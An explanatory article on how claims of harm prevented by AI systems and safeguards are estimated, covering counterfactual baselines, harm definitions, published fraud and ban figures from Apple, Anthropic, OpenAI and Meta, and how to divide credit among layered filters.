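# How harms prevented by AI systems and safeguards are measured

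## What a claim of prevented harm says

A prevented-harm figure is a published number of harms, losses or deaths that its publisher says an AI system or safeguard prevented. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system or its users from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, banning accounts or having a person review its use. AI companies report the requests their models refused and the accounts they closed, and payment platforms report the fraud they blocked. Makers of self-driving cars estimate the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and developers of medical software count the errors it caught. Each figure depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system or safeguard, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so each figure relies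 on an estimate, whether or not the publisher presents it as one.

In May 2026 Apple published such a figure for its App Store. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), human reviewers and machine-learning models together stopped that amount in 2025, bringing the six-year total to more than $11.2 billion. Later in the same announcement, Apple omits "potentially" and calls the $2.2 billion fraudulent transactions. Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025) also uses both wordings, for more than $2 billion in 2024. Apple adds that in 2025 it kept thieves from using more than 5.4 million stolen credit cards. It does not explain how it calculated these numbers or what it assumes would have happened otherwise.

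The $2.2 billion equals the loss that Apple's customers, developers and banks escaped only if five conditions hold. Every stopped payment must have been a real fraud, not a traveller's purchase from an unfamiliar country. The bank must not have been going to decline the payment anyway. The thief, once refused, must not have spent the same card in another shop. The price on the order must equal what somebody would have lost, although a game token costs next to nothing to produce. Repeated attempts must be counted once, so that a thief who tried one $100 purchase five times adds $100 to the total, not $500. Some of these conditions may well hold for most of the payments, but a reader of the announcement cannot tell.

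### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe why prevented harm is hard to measure. Each payment, request or person has two possible results: Y(1) with the safeguard and Y(0) without it. Each value is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The safeguard prevented a harm if Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, caused one if Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, and made no difference if the two values are equal. Any real payment either met the safeguard or did not, so only one of the two values can be observed. The other may not even have a definite value. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) argues that a researcher can generally learn what would have happened to one individual only by first assuming that the answer is fixed rather than a matter of chance.

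"Without the safeguard" also needs to be defined. The baseline is the no-safeguard case chosen for comparison, such as the same model unguarded, no model released at all, or an average human driver. An AI company that compares its guarded chatbot with the same chatbot unguarded can find that its safeguards prevent a great deal of misuse. If the baseline is instead releasing no chatbot, nobody could have misused it, so the guarded version can at best match that baseline.

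*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case in which a manufacturer and a driver would choose different baselines. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead of it on a highway and will hit it within 8 seconds. The car is designed to give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so there isn't time to hand him control, and it steers into the safety fence, injuring him. Compared with a baseline of doing nothing, the car spared Bob a much worse injury. Bob prefers to compare with a baseline in which the car alerted him, because he believes he would then have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, the manufacturer can count the crash as prevented harm and Bob can sue over it without either being wrong about the facts.

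Once there is a baseline, the size of the effect can go into three different numbers. Gross prevented harm counts the harms avoided. Net prevented harm subtracts the harms that the safeguard itself caused and those that occurred by another route. The prevented fraction is the share of expected harm that did not occur:

prevented fraction = (expected harm − observed harm) ÷ expected harm

If 100 of every 1,000 users would have lost money to fraud without a safeguard and 40 did with one, the prevented fraction is 60%. Apple's $2.2 billion is a gross figure. *Apple Uses AI to Block Billions in App Store Fraud* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that the same system wrongly flagged legitimate developers and caused them economic harm. The entry is a machine-written summary that does not represent the OECD's official views, so it is weak evidence of how large that harm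 was. A net figure would subtract the developers' losses, but Apple does not give one.

### From blocked events to losses avoided

A blocked event is a request, payment, message or account that a safeguard stopped. It is not yet a prevented harm. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to multiply the number of blocks by a chain of fractions and then by a sum of money (or of injuries, or deaths):

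prevented loss = blocks × share that were truly malicious × share that this safeguard alone stopped × share that someone would have acted on × share that would have succeeded × share with no other route × loss per success

Each fraction is a share of what remains after the previous step. People who would have slipped past every other safeguard are probably more capable than the average wrongdoer, so a success rate for wrongdoers in general would underestimate how often they succeed.

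The following numbers are hypothetical and describe no real company.

| Step | Assumed value | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked events | | 1,000,000 |
| Truly malicious | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| Stopped by this safeguard alone | 0.4 | 20,000 |
| Someone would have acted | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| The attempt would have succeeded | 0.2 | 400 |
| No other route to the same harm | 0.5 | 200 |
| Loss per success | $1,000 | $200,000 |

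A publisher that counted each of the same million blocks as a $1,000 loss avoided would report $1 billion, 5,000 times as much.

The $200,000 estimate is very sensitive to the five fractions behind it. Doubling all five raises it to $6.4 million, and halving them lowers it to $6,250. The high estimate is 1,024 times the low one, even though no fraction has changed by more than a factor of two from its original value. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but an analyst who errs by a factor of two in the same direction at every step, out of caution or loyalty to an employer, will be off by a factor of 32.

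How much the chain reduces a claimed figure depends on what the safeguard blocks. A thief who types in a stolen card number has already acted, so for Apple's blocked payments the third fraction is close to one. A person who asks a chatbot how to pick a lock may be writing a novel, locked out, or just curious. The value of blocked payments is therefore a much closer measure of prevented losses than the number of refused questions is of prevented crimes.

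The chain also gives only part of the net figure, because it subtracts harm that would have happened by another route but not the losses the safeguard caused innocent people. In the hypothetical case, 950,000 of the million blocks affected people who meant no harm. If each of those blocks cost someone about 21 cents' worth of time or business, the losses would cancel the entire $200,000.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

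An experiment can remove some of this guesswork. Researchers give the safeguard to a random half of the users, withhold it from the others, and compare the rates of harm. If 10% of the unprotected users and 4% of the protected ones suffer harm, in a trial so large that chance plays no part in the result, the safeguard lowered the rate of harm by six percentage points. It saved at least 6% of users from harm, and may have saved more.

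Every user belongs to one of four groups: those who come to harm either way, those who come to harm only without the safeguard, those who come to harm only with it, and those who never do. In the trial, the first and second groups total 10% of users, and the first and third total 4%. The data don't determine the size of the first group, which can be anything from 0% to 4%. If it is 4%, the safeguard prevented harm to 6% of users and caused harm to none. If it is 0%, the safeguard prevented harm to 10% and caused harm to 4%. The share of users spared harm is therefore between 6% and 10%, and is always six points higher than the share newly harmed. Of the users who would have come to harm without the safeguard, it protected between 60% and 100%.

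A safeguard can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. For instance, fraud alerts sent by text message can accustom customers to trusting fake messages that appear to come from their bank.

Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that these limits are the tightest possible even with unlimited data, because no user appears in both halves of the trial. His example is a test of two versions of a website in which half the users shown each version click. The change may have affected no one, or it may have won over half the users and put off the other half. The corresponding limits on the prevented share come from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), a paper that dates from 2000. The lower limit is the difference between the two rates, here 6%. The upper limit is 10%, the smaller of the share of users who suffer harm without the safeguard (10%) and the share who escape it with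 the safeguard (96%).

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the safeguard never harms anyone, a condition that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the newly harmed share is zero and the prevented share is exactly 6%, but the trial cannot confirm that assumption. Knowing more about the users can also help, and Kallus's limits use such information. In the imaginary trial, half the users might be newcomers, whose rate of harm falls from 20% to zero, and the other half old customers, whose rate rises from zero to 8%. The overall rates are still 10% and 4%, but now we know that the safeguard saved exactly 10% of users and newly harmed 4%, which is the end of the range with the most new harm. A less informative division of the users might not narrow the range at all. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) starts from Tian and Pearl's limits and tightens them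 with partial knowledge of what causes what.

A trial gives a firm net figure for the outcome it measures but does not establish the gross figure. Totals of blocked events are gross figures, and most announcements concern the gross figure. Trials are better evidence, but they measure the net figure, which is usually more useful for deciding whether to keep the safeguard.

### Harm against a default action

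Whether the hidden split between the saved and the newly harmed should count for anything is a matter of dispute. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, hold that it should, and offer a formal definition of harm to go with their view. They compare how well off a person is after an action with how well off the same person would have been under a default action, which plays the part of the baseline. With U for the person's utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for them:

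harm = expected value of max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

benefit = expected value of max{0, U(actual) − U(default)}

The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Taking the maximum with zero keeps gains out of the harm and losses out of the benefit, so one person's gain does not reduce the harm counted for another. Richens and colleagues prove that the average difference in utility between the action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. If utility measures only whether the person escaped harm, the expected benefit is the gross prevented share in the trial above, and the average difference is the six points.

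Richens and colleagues' leading example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Treatment 1 kills no one, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. The expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, and the expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. A computer program that compares only survival rates would rate the two treatments equally.

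A trial could not distinguish the two treatments, because in both cases survival rises from 50% to 80%, and the share of patients killed by the treatment who would otherwise have lived could be anything from 0% to 20%. Telling them apart requires knowing how each treatment works. The same is true of two fraud filters with equal net results, if one misses some thieves but harms no honest traders, while the other catches more thieves and ruins a few honest traders.

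Richens and colleagues' definition leaves the choice of default action to whoever is asking about harm, though they show that an ordinary sentence often implies one. If a doctor withholds a treatment that the guidelines require and the patient dies, the natural default is giving the treatment, so the doctor did harm. A bystander with no duty of care who also does nothing has failed to help the patient but has not harmed them.

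Critics object to giving counterfactual harm a separate weight. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, point out that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than one that compares death rates. For example, if treatment 2 saved 81% instead of 80%, a doctor with a strong enough aversion to causing harm would still choose treatment 1, and one more patient per hundred would die. Sarvet and Stensrud contrast this approach with an "interventionist" one, which calls an action harmful only if it makes the average outcome worse, and a trial can test that. The choice of approach may make little practical difference. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that supporters of either approach will make the same decisions in uncontroversial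 settings.

A newer objection concerns choices among more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an invented example in which patients with latent tuberculosis can receive strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment, and outcomes are ranked from death up to a cure without side effects. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Comparing the options in pairs by how many patients do better gives a circular ranking, because the count ignores how much each person gains or loses. If the outcomes are scored from one to six, all three options have the same average. A company that replaced its safeguard twice, and could show each time that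 at least as many users gained as lost, might likewise end up with a safeguard that leaves most of its users worse off than having none.

### A second cause behind the first

Comparison with a counterfactual can give an implausible result when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Philosophers call this preemption. In an example that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Because Bob would have lost his clubs either way, the comparison implies that Alice did him no harm.

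They propose comparing outcomes along chosen causal paths only. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and indirectly by leaving Eve nothing to steal. To isolate the direct effect, they compare what happened with a case in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve does nothing, just as she did in reality. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice's theft did him direct harm. The total comparison, which includes both paths, still gives zero harm because Eve would have stolen the clubs if Alice hadn't.

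Two groups of researchers disagree about whether a modeller should choose which causal paths to block, and neither has a rule that fits every case. Richens and colleagues compare two examples. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a more skilled thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The causal structure is identical, yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not harm the captive. A formula can give both answers only if someone specifies which paths matter. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to pick the paths can tailor the result. They prefer a single definition, which looks for actual causes of an outcome worse than some default level of well-being. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of a drowning soldier whose officer does not swim out to him and who is killed by an enemy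 sharpshooter. Had the officer tried to reach him, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition Beckers and colleagues prefer holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not shoot, so it implies that the officer harmed a man he could not have saved.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) show in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that even randomised trials give only upper and lower limits for the share of people harmed along each path. These shares need not add up to the total share harmed. In one of their examples, the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other half, but nobody is worse off overall.

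The same problem arises in reverse with safeguards. Apple may decline a stolen card that the bank would have declined a second later, or a chatbot may refuse a request and the user gets the answer from another chatbot. Each safeguard did its job if we consider only its direct effect, and that may be the right way to judge whether Apple's filter works or whether its engineers deserve a bonus. But a figure for dollars or deaths prevented is a claim about how much more harm there would have been in the world without the safeguard. That figure has to account for the bank and the other chatbot, so it is zero in both cases.

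## What labs and platforms count when they report blocked misuse

Unlike Apple, AI companies seldom put a dollar value on what they stopped. They usually publish counts of blocked events, such as banned accounts or criminal networks shut out. An estimate of prevented losses starts with such a count, but readers have to supply the fractions to multiply it by, such as the share of blocked events that would have caused harm.

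### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the number of accounts it bans each half-year. It gave the first count in *Platform Security* (2025), the second in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the next two in the January and July 2026 editions of that page.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
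|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans fell by more than a third, doubled, and then rose almost eightfold. Anthropic does not explain the rise. It lists the rules that can lead to a ban, but it does not divide the total by rule or give the number of accounts that Claude has. The total depends on four quantities:

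bans = V × c + (N − V) × f

Here N is the number of accounts, V is the number that break the rules, c is the share of rule-breaking accounts that the company catches, and f is the share of innocent accounts that it bans by mistake. Anthropic publishes none of these figures.

More customers would bring more bans even if people behaved as before. *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that Claude's paid subscribers more than doubled in early 2026, based on card payments by about 28 million US consumers. Doubling the 1.45 million bans gives about 3 million, which leaves most of the rise unexplained. Revenue grew much faster, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). If accounts had grown as fast as revenue,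 that growth alone could explain nearly all the new bans. They probably grew more slowly, since one large business can spend as much as thousands of individuals.

Anthropic also changed the list of grounds. Up to August 2025 it named only its usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. In January 2026 it added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, the places where it offers its products. The total may therefore include a student who uses Claude for homework in an unsupported country as well as somebody who writes ransomware. The new wording arrived with the count of 1.45 million, so it cannot by itself explain the jump that followed, although stricter enforcement of the added rules might. Anthropic also widened the regional rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, barring organisations more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported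 regions, wherever those organisations operate. The next count may also include people who repeatedly abuse Claude, because *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) describes a usage policy that targets them.

Repeat registration could also inflate the total, since one person who opens ten accounts and loses them all adds ten bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes organised use of false accounts for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Hacker News in *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). A count of bans gives every account the same weight, however serious the misuse. Those 24,000 accounts equal only 0.2% of the bans in the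 first half of 2026, although Anthropic considered the campaigns serious enough to cite as an argument for export controls.

It is harder to tell how much of a rise in reports comes from better detection, but Anthropic's child-safety figures suggest how a breakdown by detection method would help. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images, produced 12,614 of them. A machine-learning classifier that looks for uncatalogued images produced another 2,018. In the previous half-year, Anthropic had reported 5,005 pieces of content. The newer figures count reports rather than pieces of content, but each hash-matching report should concern at least one file.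 Hash matching alone therefore appears to have found at least two and a half times as much as all methods had found six months earlier, so the classifier cannot be the main reason for the rise.

The appeals are weaker evidence. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, which could mean that a larger share of bans were mistaken or that reviewers became more lenient. The number of appeals stayed at about 3.5 for every 100 bans. People who run throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, so this rate would probably have dropped if such accounts made up nearly all of the increase in bans, unless their owners also automate their appeals.

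The two explanations have opposite implications for safety. For example, a company that catches 10% of its million rule-breaking accounts bans 100,000 and misses 900,000. If it improves its detection until it catches 80%, it bans 800,000 and misses 200,000. If misuse instead grows to eight million accounts and the company still catches 10%, it also bans 800,000 but misses 7.2 million.

### OpenAI's scam ratio

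OpenAI estimates in a case study from *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. In *Scam operations* (2025), a web version of the same case study, OpenAI says people use it this way "millions of times a month". It does not explain how it arrived at either figure. A summary of a talk by Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator, on the company's community forum states the ratio in interactions and omits the words "up to".

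A protective interaction presumably begins when someone asks whether a message or an offer is genuine. Many of those people already suspect a scam and would not have paid. Some ask about a message that turns out to be genuine, and others ask about the same message several times. OpenAI's example is a screenshot from one of its own investigators, who pasted in a fake job offer and was not at risk of falling for it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT helped people correctly identify every scam operation in the report, but this does not show how often ChatGPT told someone that a scam was safe.

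OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises. Scammers mostly ask for translations, messages and social media posts, and OpenAI acknowledges that many malicious users' requests fall into a "gray zone", where the same prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on context. If OpenAI recognises a share r of all scam use and counts protective use correctly, the true ratio of protective use to scam use is 3r to 1. The ratio would be 1.5 to 1 if OpenAI recognised half of all scam use, and 1 to 1 if it recognised a third.

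Even a perfect count of uses would not give a ratio of losses, because one use can affect more people than another. A person who checks a message protects one household at best, while a scammer can reuse one reply many times. OpenAI describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write text messages and then sent them in bulk to US phone numbers. The group also had ChatGPT translate a whole staged conversation among pretend investors in a single block.

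Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT handles three million scam checks and one million scam uses a month. If one check in 100 prevents a $500 loss, the checks save $15 million. If one scam use in 1,000 takes $5,000 from a victim, losses total $5 million. If the rate is one in 100, losses total $50 million. The ratio of checks to scam uses is three to one in both cases. These totals don't account for people who, without ChatGPT, would have asked a relative, or scammers who would have used another translator.

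OpenAI did not update the ratio in the summary of its next large report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). That report focuses more on what individual operations achieved before OpenAI banned them.

### Operations that had already reached victims

Companies often say they "disrupted" attacks that were already under way, not just ones they stopped before anyone was hurt. The February report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men and then charged them for a series of invented "missions". OpenAI judged that it was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Judging by their messages, the scammers took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and scam workers may exaggerate to their supervisors.

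The ban could only have prevented losses after it took effect, so the number of people it spared depends on how long the scam would otherwise have lasted. If the scam had 300 victims a month and would have run for another six months, the ban could have spared 1,800 people. But it may have spared hardly any if the group switched to another company's model the same week.

The evidence in other cases is similar. In a second Cambodian operation, people posing as lawyers offered to recover money for fraud victims. Their messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not confirm this either, though public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms provided some outside evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another group. According to *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), from the Chinese technology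 site IT之家, OpenAI did not know the total losses, though some of the scammers had mentioned victims who lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI began that investigation after a tip from WhatsApp, so its own monitoring might not have caught the group.

Anthropic's threat reports also include attacks that succeeded. In August 2025 the company described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign against about 30 targets. The attackers broke into a small number of them.

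Propaganda campaigns are easier to assess from outside, because anyone can look up their followers and views. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a Russian network that promoted a fake think tank, and judged in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had reached relatively small audiences. Outsiders can correct such judgements. In 2024 OpenAI rated the impact of another Russian operation, Stop News, as fairly high because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation, whose main account on X had 172 followers.

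Labs usually don't learn what a user does after a refusal, but one case in the February report was an exception. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. If the user had not returned, the refusal would have appeared to stop the campaign.

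In the October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that ChatGPT gave a group of Russian-speaking malware developers any capability they could not have got from public sources. This is reassuring about the risk of releasing the model, but if the developers could get the same capabilities elsewhere, banning them did little more than slow them down. A company that reports both that its model contributes little to harm and that its bans prevent a large amount of harm needs to explain how both can be true.

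### The missing denominator

The ban counts lack at least three totals that readers could use to calculate rates. With the number of attempts, readers could work out the share that the safeguard stopped. With the number of users, they could distinguish growth in misuse from growth in the business. The third missing total is the number of harms that got through, which the company often cannot know because it sees only what happens on its own service.

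Companies also count different units. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network may be a handful of accounts or a scam centre with several departments, so this figure cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's millions of accounts.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same gap. The AI Incident Database, which editors compile largely from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million to 300 million. Incidents per user may therefore have fallen by about half even as the count rose, though this comparison is crude because many of the incidents had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The count also depends on press interest and victims' willingness to come forward, which both change from year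 to year. Such databases record few successes of safeguards, because harms that did not happen rarely make the news.

Near-miss reports are meant to fill part of that gap. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the OECD uses the related term "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Aviation has the most experience with near-miss reports. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report dangerous situations. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA cautions that the number of reports is a minimum and doesn't show how often such situations occur. A rise may mean flying has become more dangerous or crews have become more willing to report.

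A near miss can also be evidence for or against a safeguard. The safeguard worked if a chatbot refused to explain how to make a poison, but it failed if the chatbot gave correct instructions and no harm followed only because the user lost interest. A company cannot use a database that records both cases as "no harm occurred" to judge whether its safeguards work.

There is little reason to expect a constant ratio of near misses to injuries for AI systems, where the near misses range from a rude answer to help with a weapon. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed such a ratio for workplaces in 1931, with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. By that rule, a company that logged 3,000 near misses could claim them as the equivalent of ten major injuries. Later safety researchers objected that the proportions vary widely with the type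 of accident, even among workplace accidents.

### Meta's proactive rate

Social media companies met these problems years before AI companies did. From 2018 Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, published a "proactive rate" for several kinds of forbidden content:

proactive rate = items the company found before a user reported them ÷ all items the company acted on

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, the share of removed posts that its software found before users reported them, rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to more than 97% in 2021. The rate excludes posts that Facebook never found, so it doesn't measure how much of all hate speech the company caught. If users post 100,000 hateful messages and the company removes 4,000, of which its software found 3,900 first, the proactive rate is 97.5% even though the company removed only 4% of the hateful messages.

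Facebook's internal estimates were close to that invented example. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from the company. In 2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. In March 2021 another team estimated the share at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

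The rate can also rise while enforcement gets worse. If a company makes reporting harder or spends less time on users' complaints, it removes fewer items that users found first, so the proactive share of its removals goes up. The Journal reported that Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and taken other steps that reduced the number of complaints, which made its software look more successful in the published statistics.

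### Prevalence

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that removals were the wrong thing to look at, because the company also limited the spread of posts that it was not certain enough to delete. Rosen pointed to prevalence:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views of content

By this measure, hate speech made up about 0.05% of views and had fallen by almost half over three quarters. The internal estimates are consistent with that figure, because a platform can delete only a small share of its hate speech and still show users little of it if few people post it or the software ranks it low.

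Prevalence is the better measure because it includes violations the safeguards missed. Reviewers judge a random sample of views, whether or not anyone flagged the content. This takes a lot of work when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a simple random sample would need about 770,000 views to get the margin of error down to a tenth of the estimate. Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where it expects violations.

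Prevalence still depends on the platform's rules. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its policy on hateful speech, so posts that the new policy allows no longer count toward prevalence. Meta also said that it would stop scanning for less serious violations and wait for users to report them, which should lower the proactive rate for that content. For the first quarter of 2025 it reported that violent and graphic content had risen to about 0.09% of Facebook views, from between 0.06% and 0.07% in the previous quarter. A count of bans could not have shown this increase. But prevalence supplies only the observed harm in the formula for the prevented fraction, and the amount of violating content people would have seen without moderation still has to be estimated.

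AI companies have published a few figures of this type. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For misuse, the nearest equivalent in 2026 comes from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. EconoTimes reported that customers Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic served and charged these customers, so their share of revenue does not measure blocked misuse. That share also leaves out violators Anthropic never identified, and combines dangerous uses with breaches of contract.

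To turn that share into a prevalence, Anthropic would have to randomly sample all conversations, including those its detectors had not flagged, and have reviewers judge them. The reviewers would then face OpenAI's gray zone. They can usually identify a hateful post by reading it, but a request to translate a friendly message looks the same whether it comes from a traveller or a romance scammer.

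## Dividing credit among several safeguards

AI companies seldom rely on only one safeguard. A guardrail, which is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs, may block a request for help with a crime. If it doesn't, the model may still refuse because of its training, and if the model answers, a reviewer may later ban the account. Some of the requests that a guardrail blocks would therefore have failed without it, which is another case of preemption. A company that tests each safeguard separately and adds up the successes counts those requests more than once.

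### Two filters and four ways to credit them

Suppose a company sends 100 harmful requests through two filters, A and B. Each filter stops 80 when it runs alone, and together they stop 90. Both filters stop the same 70 requests, each stops 10 that the other misses, and 10 get past both.

Standalone credit gives each filter everything it would stop on its own. Last-added credit gives it only what it stops that the other filter doesn't. Credit in order gives the first filter its full 80 and the second the remaining 10. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages what a filter adds across every order in which the company could have installed the filters. Filter A adds 80 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 45.

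| Rule | A | B | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 80 | 80 | 160 | How much would this filter stop if it were the only one? |
| Last-added | 10 | 10 | 20 | How much more harm would get through if we removed this filter and kept the other? |
| In order, A first | 80 | 10 | 90 | How much did each filter add when we installed it? |
| Shapley value | 45 | 45 | 90 | How should we split the total between the two teams? |

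The standalone credits add up to 160, although the company sent only 100 requests. Epidemiologists get the same kind of surplus when they divide disease among its causes. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that the shares of heart disease due to smoking, inactivity and poor diet can total more than 100% because one case can have several causes.

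Last-added credit is the right measure for a claim about how much more harm there would be without a safeguard, provided the other safeguards would have stayed in place. But a company can go wrong if it acts on several last-added credits at once. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each gets zero credit. Two identical filters that stop the same 80 requests would also get zero credit each. The company could switch off either filter without letting any of those requests through, but if it switched off both, all 80 would get through.

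Sempere prefers Shapley values, which always add up to the total and don't reward anyone for arriving last, but also shows that they depend on how the analyst groups the contributors. If the maker of filter A installed a second copy, which would catch nothing new, the two copies would together get credit for 56.7 of the 90 stopped requests, and B's credit would fall from 45 to 33.3. The Shapley value is also a poor guide to whether a filter is worth keeping. With the original two filters, B gets credit for 45 requests, but removing it would let through only 10 more.

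Microsoft (2026) published last-added figures for email filters, comparing systems that used only its own filter, Defender, with systems that layered another vendor's filter behind it. Over four quarters, the added filters increased the catch of malicious messages by an average of 0.29% and of spam by 0.68%, though they improved filtering of promotional mail by 15%. A filter behind Defender can catch only what Defender missed, so these figures don't measure how well the other products would work alone. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in making those products look unnecessary. Check Point, a competitor, replied in *Prevention Before the Inbox* that its count is low because its design aims to stop threats before delivery and leave little to do afterwards.

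### Preventing a loss and recovering it

When one control acts before another, it seems natural to credit them in that order. *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework* (2026), guidance from the International Public Sector Fraud Forum, gives the example of a recovery step that would recover 20% of fraud losses on its own. If an earlier control has already prevented 20% of the fraud, the recovery step still recovers 20% of what remains, but that is only 16% of the original loss. Together they save 36%, rather than the 40% found by adding their separate rates.

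The same guidance mentions two preventive controls that each reduce fraud by 10% when used alone, but together reduce it by 15%. The second control does become less effective here, because the pair would reduce fraud by 19% if the second still stopped 10% of the fraud that reached it.

To avoid counting savings twice, the guidance suggests estimating the savings from the earliest control first, then using the fraud that remains as the counterfactual for the next one. It cautions that the estimates become less reliable at later stages. The method also credits the first control with money that the second would have recovered. In the framework's worked example, an invented subsidy scheme for green homes is expected to lose $23.3 million to fraud and error in its third year. A digital claims process prevents 72% of that, or $16.8 million, and a compliance team recovers half of the rest, leaving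 a final loss of about $3.3 million. Without the digital process, the team would have recovered half of the full amount, leaving a loss of $11.65 million. The digital process therefore reduced the final loss by about $8.4 million, half of the $16.8 million credited to it.

The framework calculates a return of 9 to 1 for the digital process over the life of the scheme. A minister should use this ratio when choosing between the digital process and no controls at all. If the compliance team would have been there anyway and would have recovered half of the losses, the minister should use a return of about 5 to 1 instead. Auditors of Medicare, the US health insurance programme, use a simpler division between actions that a fraud-detection system started and actions that it only assisted.

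A safeguard can also stop receiving credit when it becomes routine. Until 2022/23, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions counted £140 million a year in savings from identity checks towards its counter-fraud work. It stopped when the checks became part of normal business. They presumably still prevent fraud, but their effect is now part of the baseline.

### A guardrail's share of the refusals

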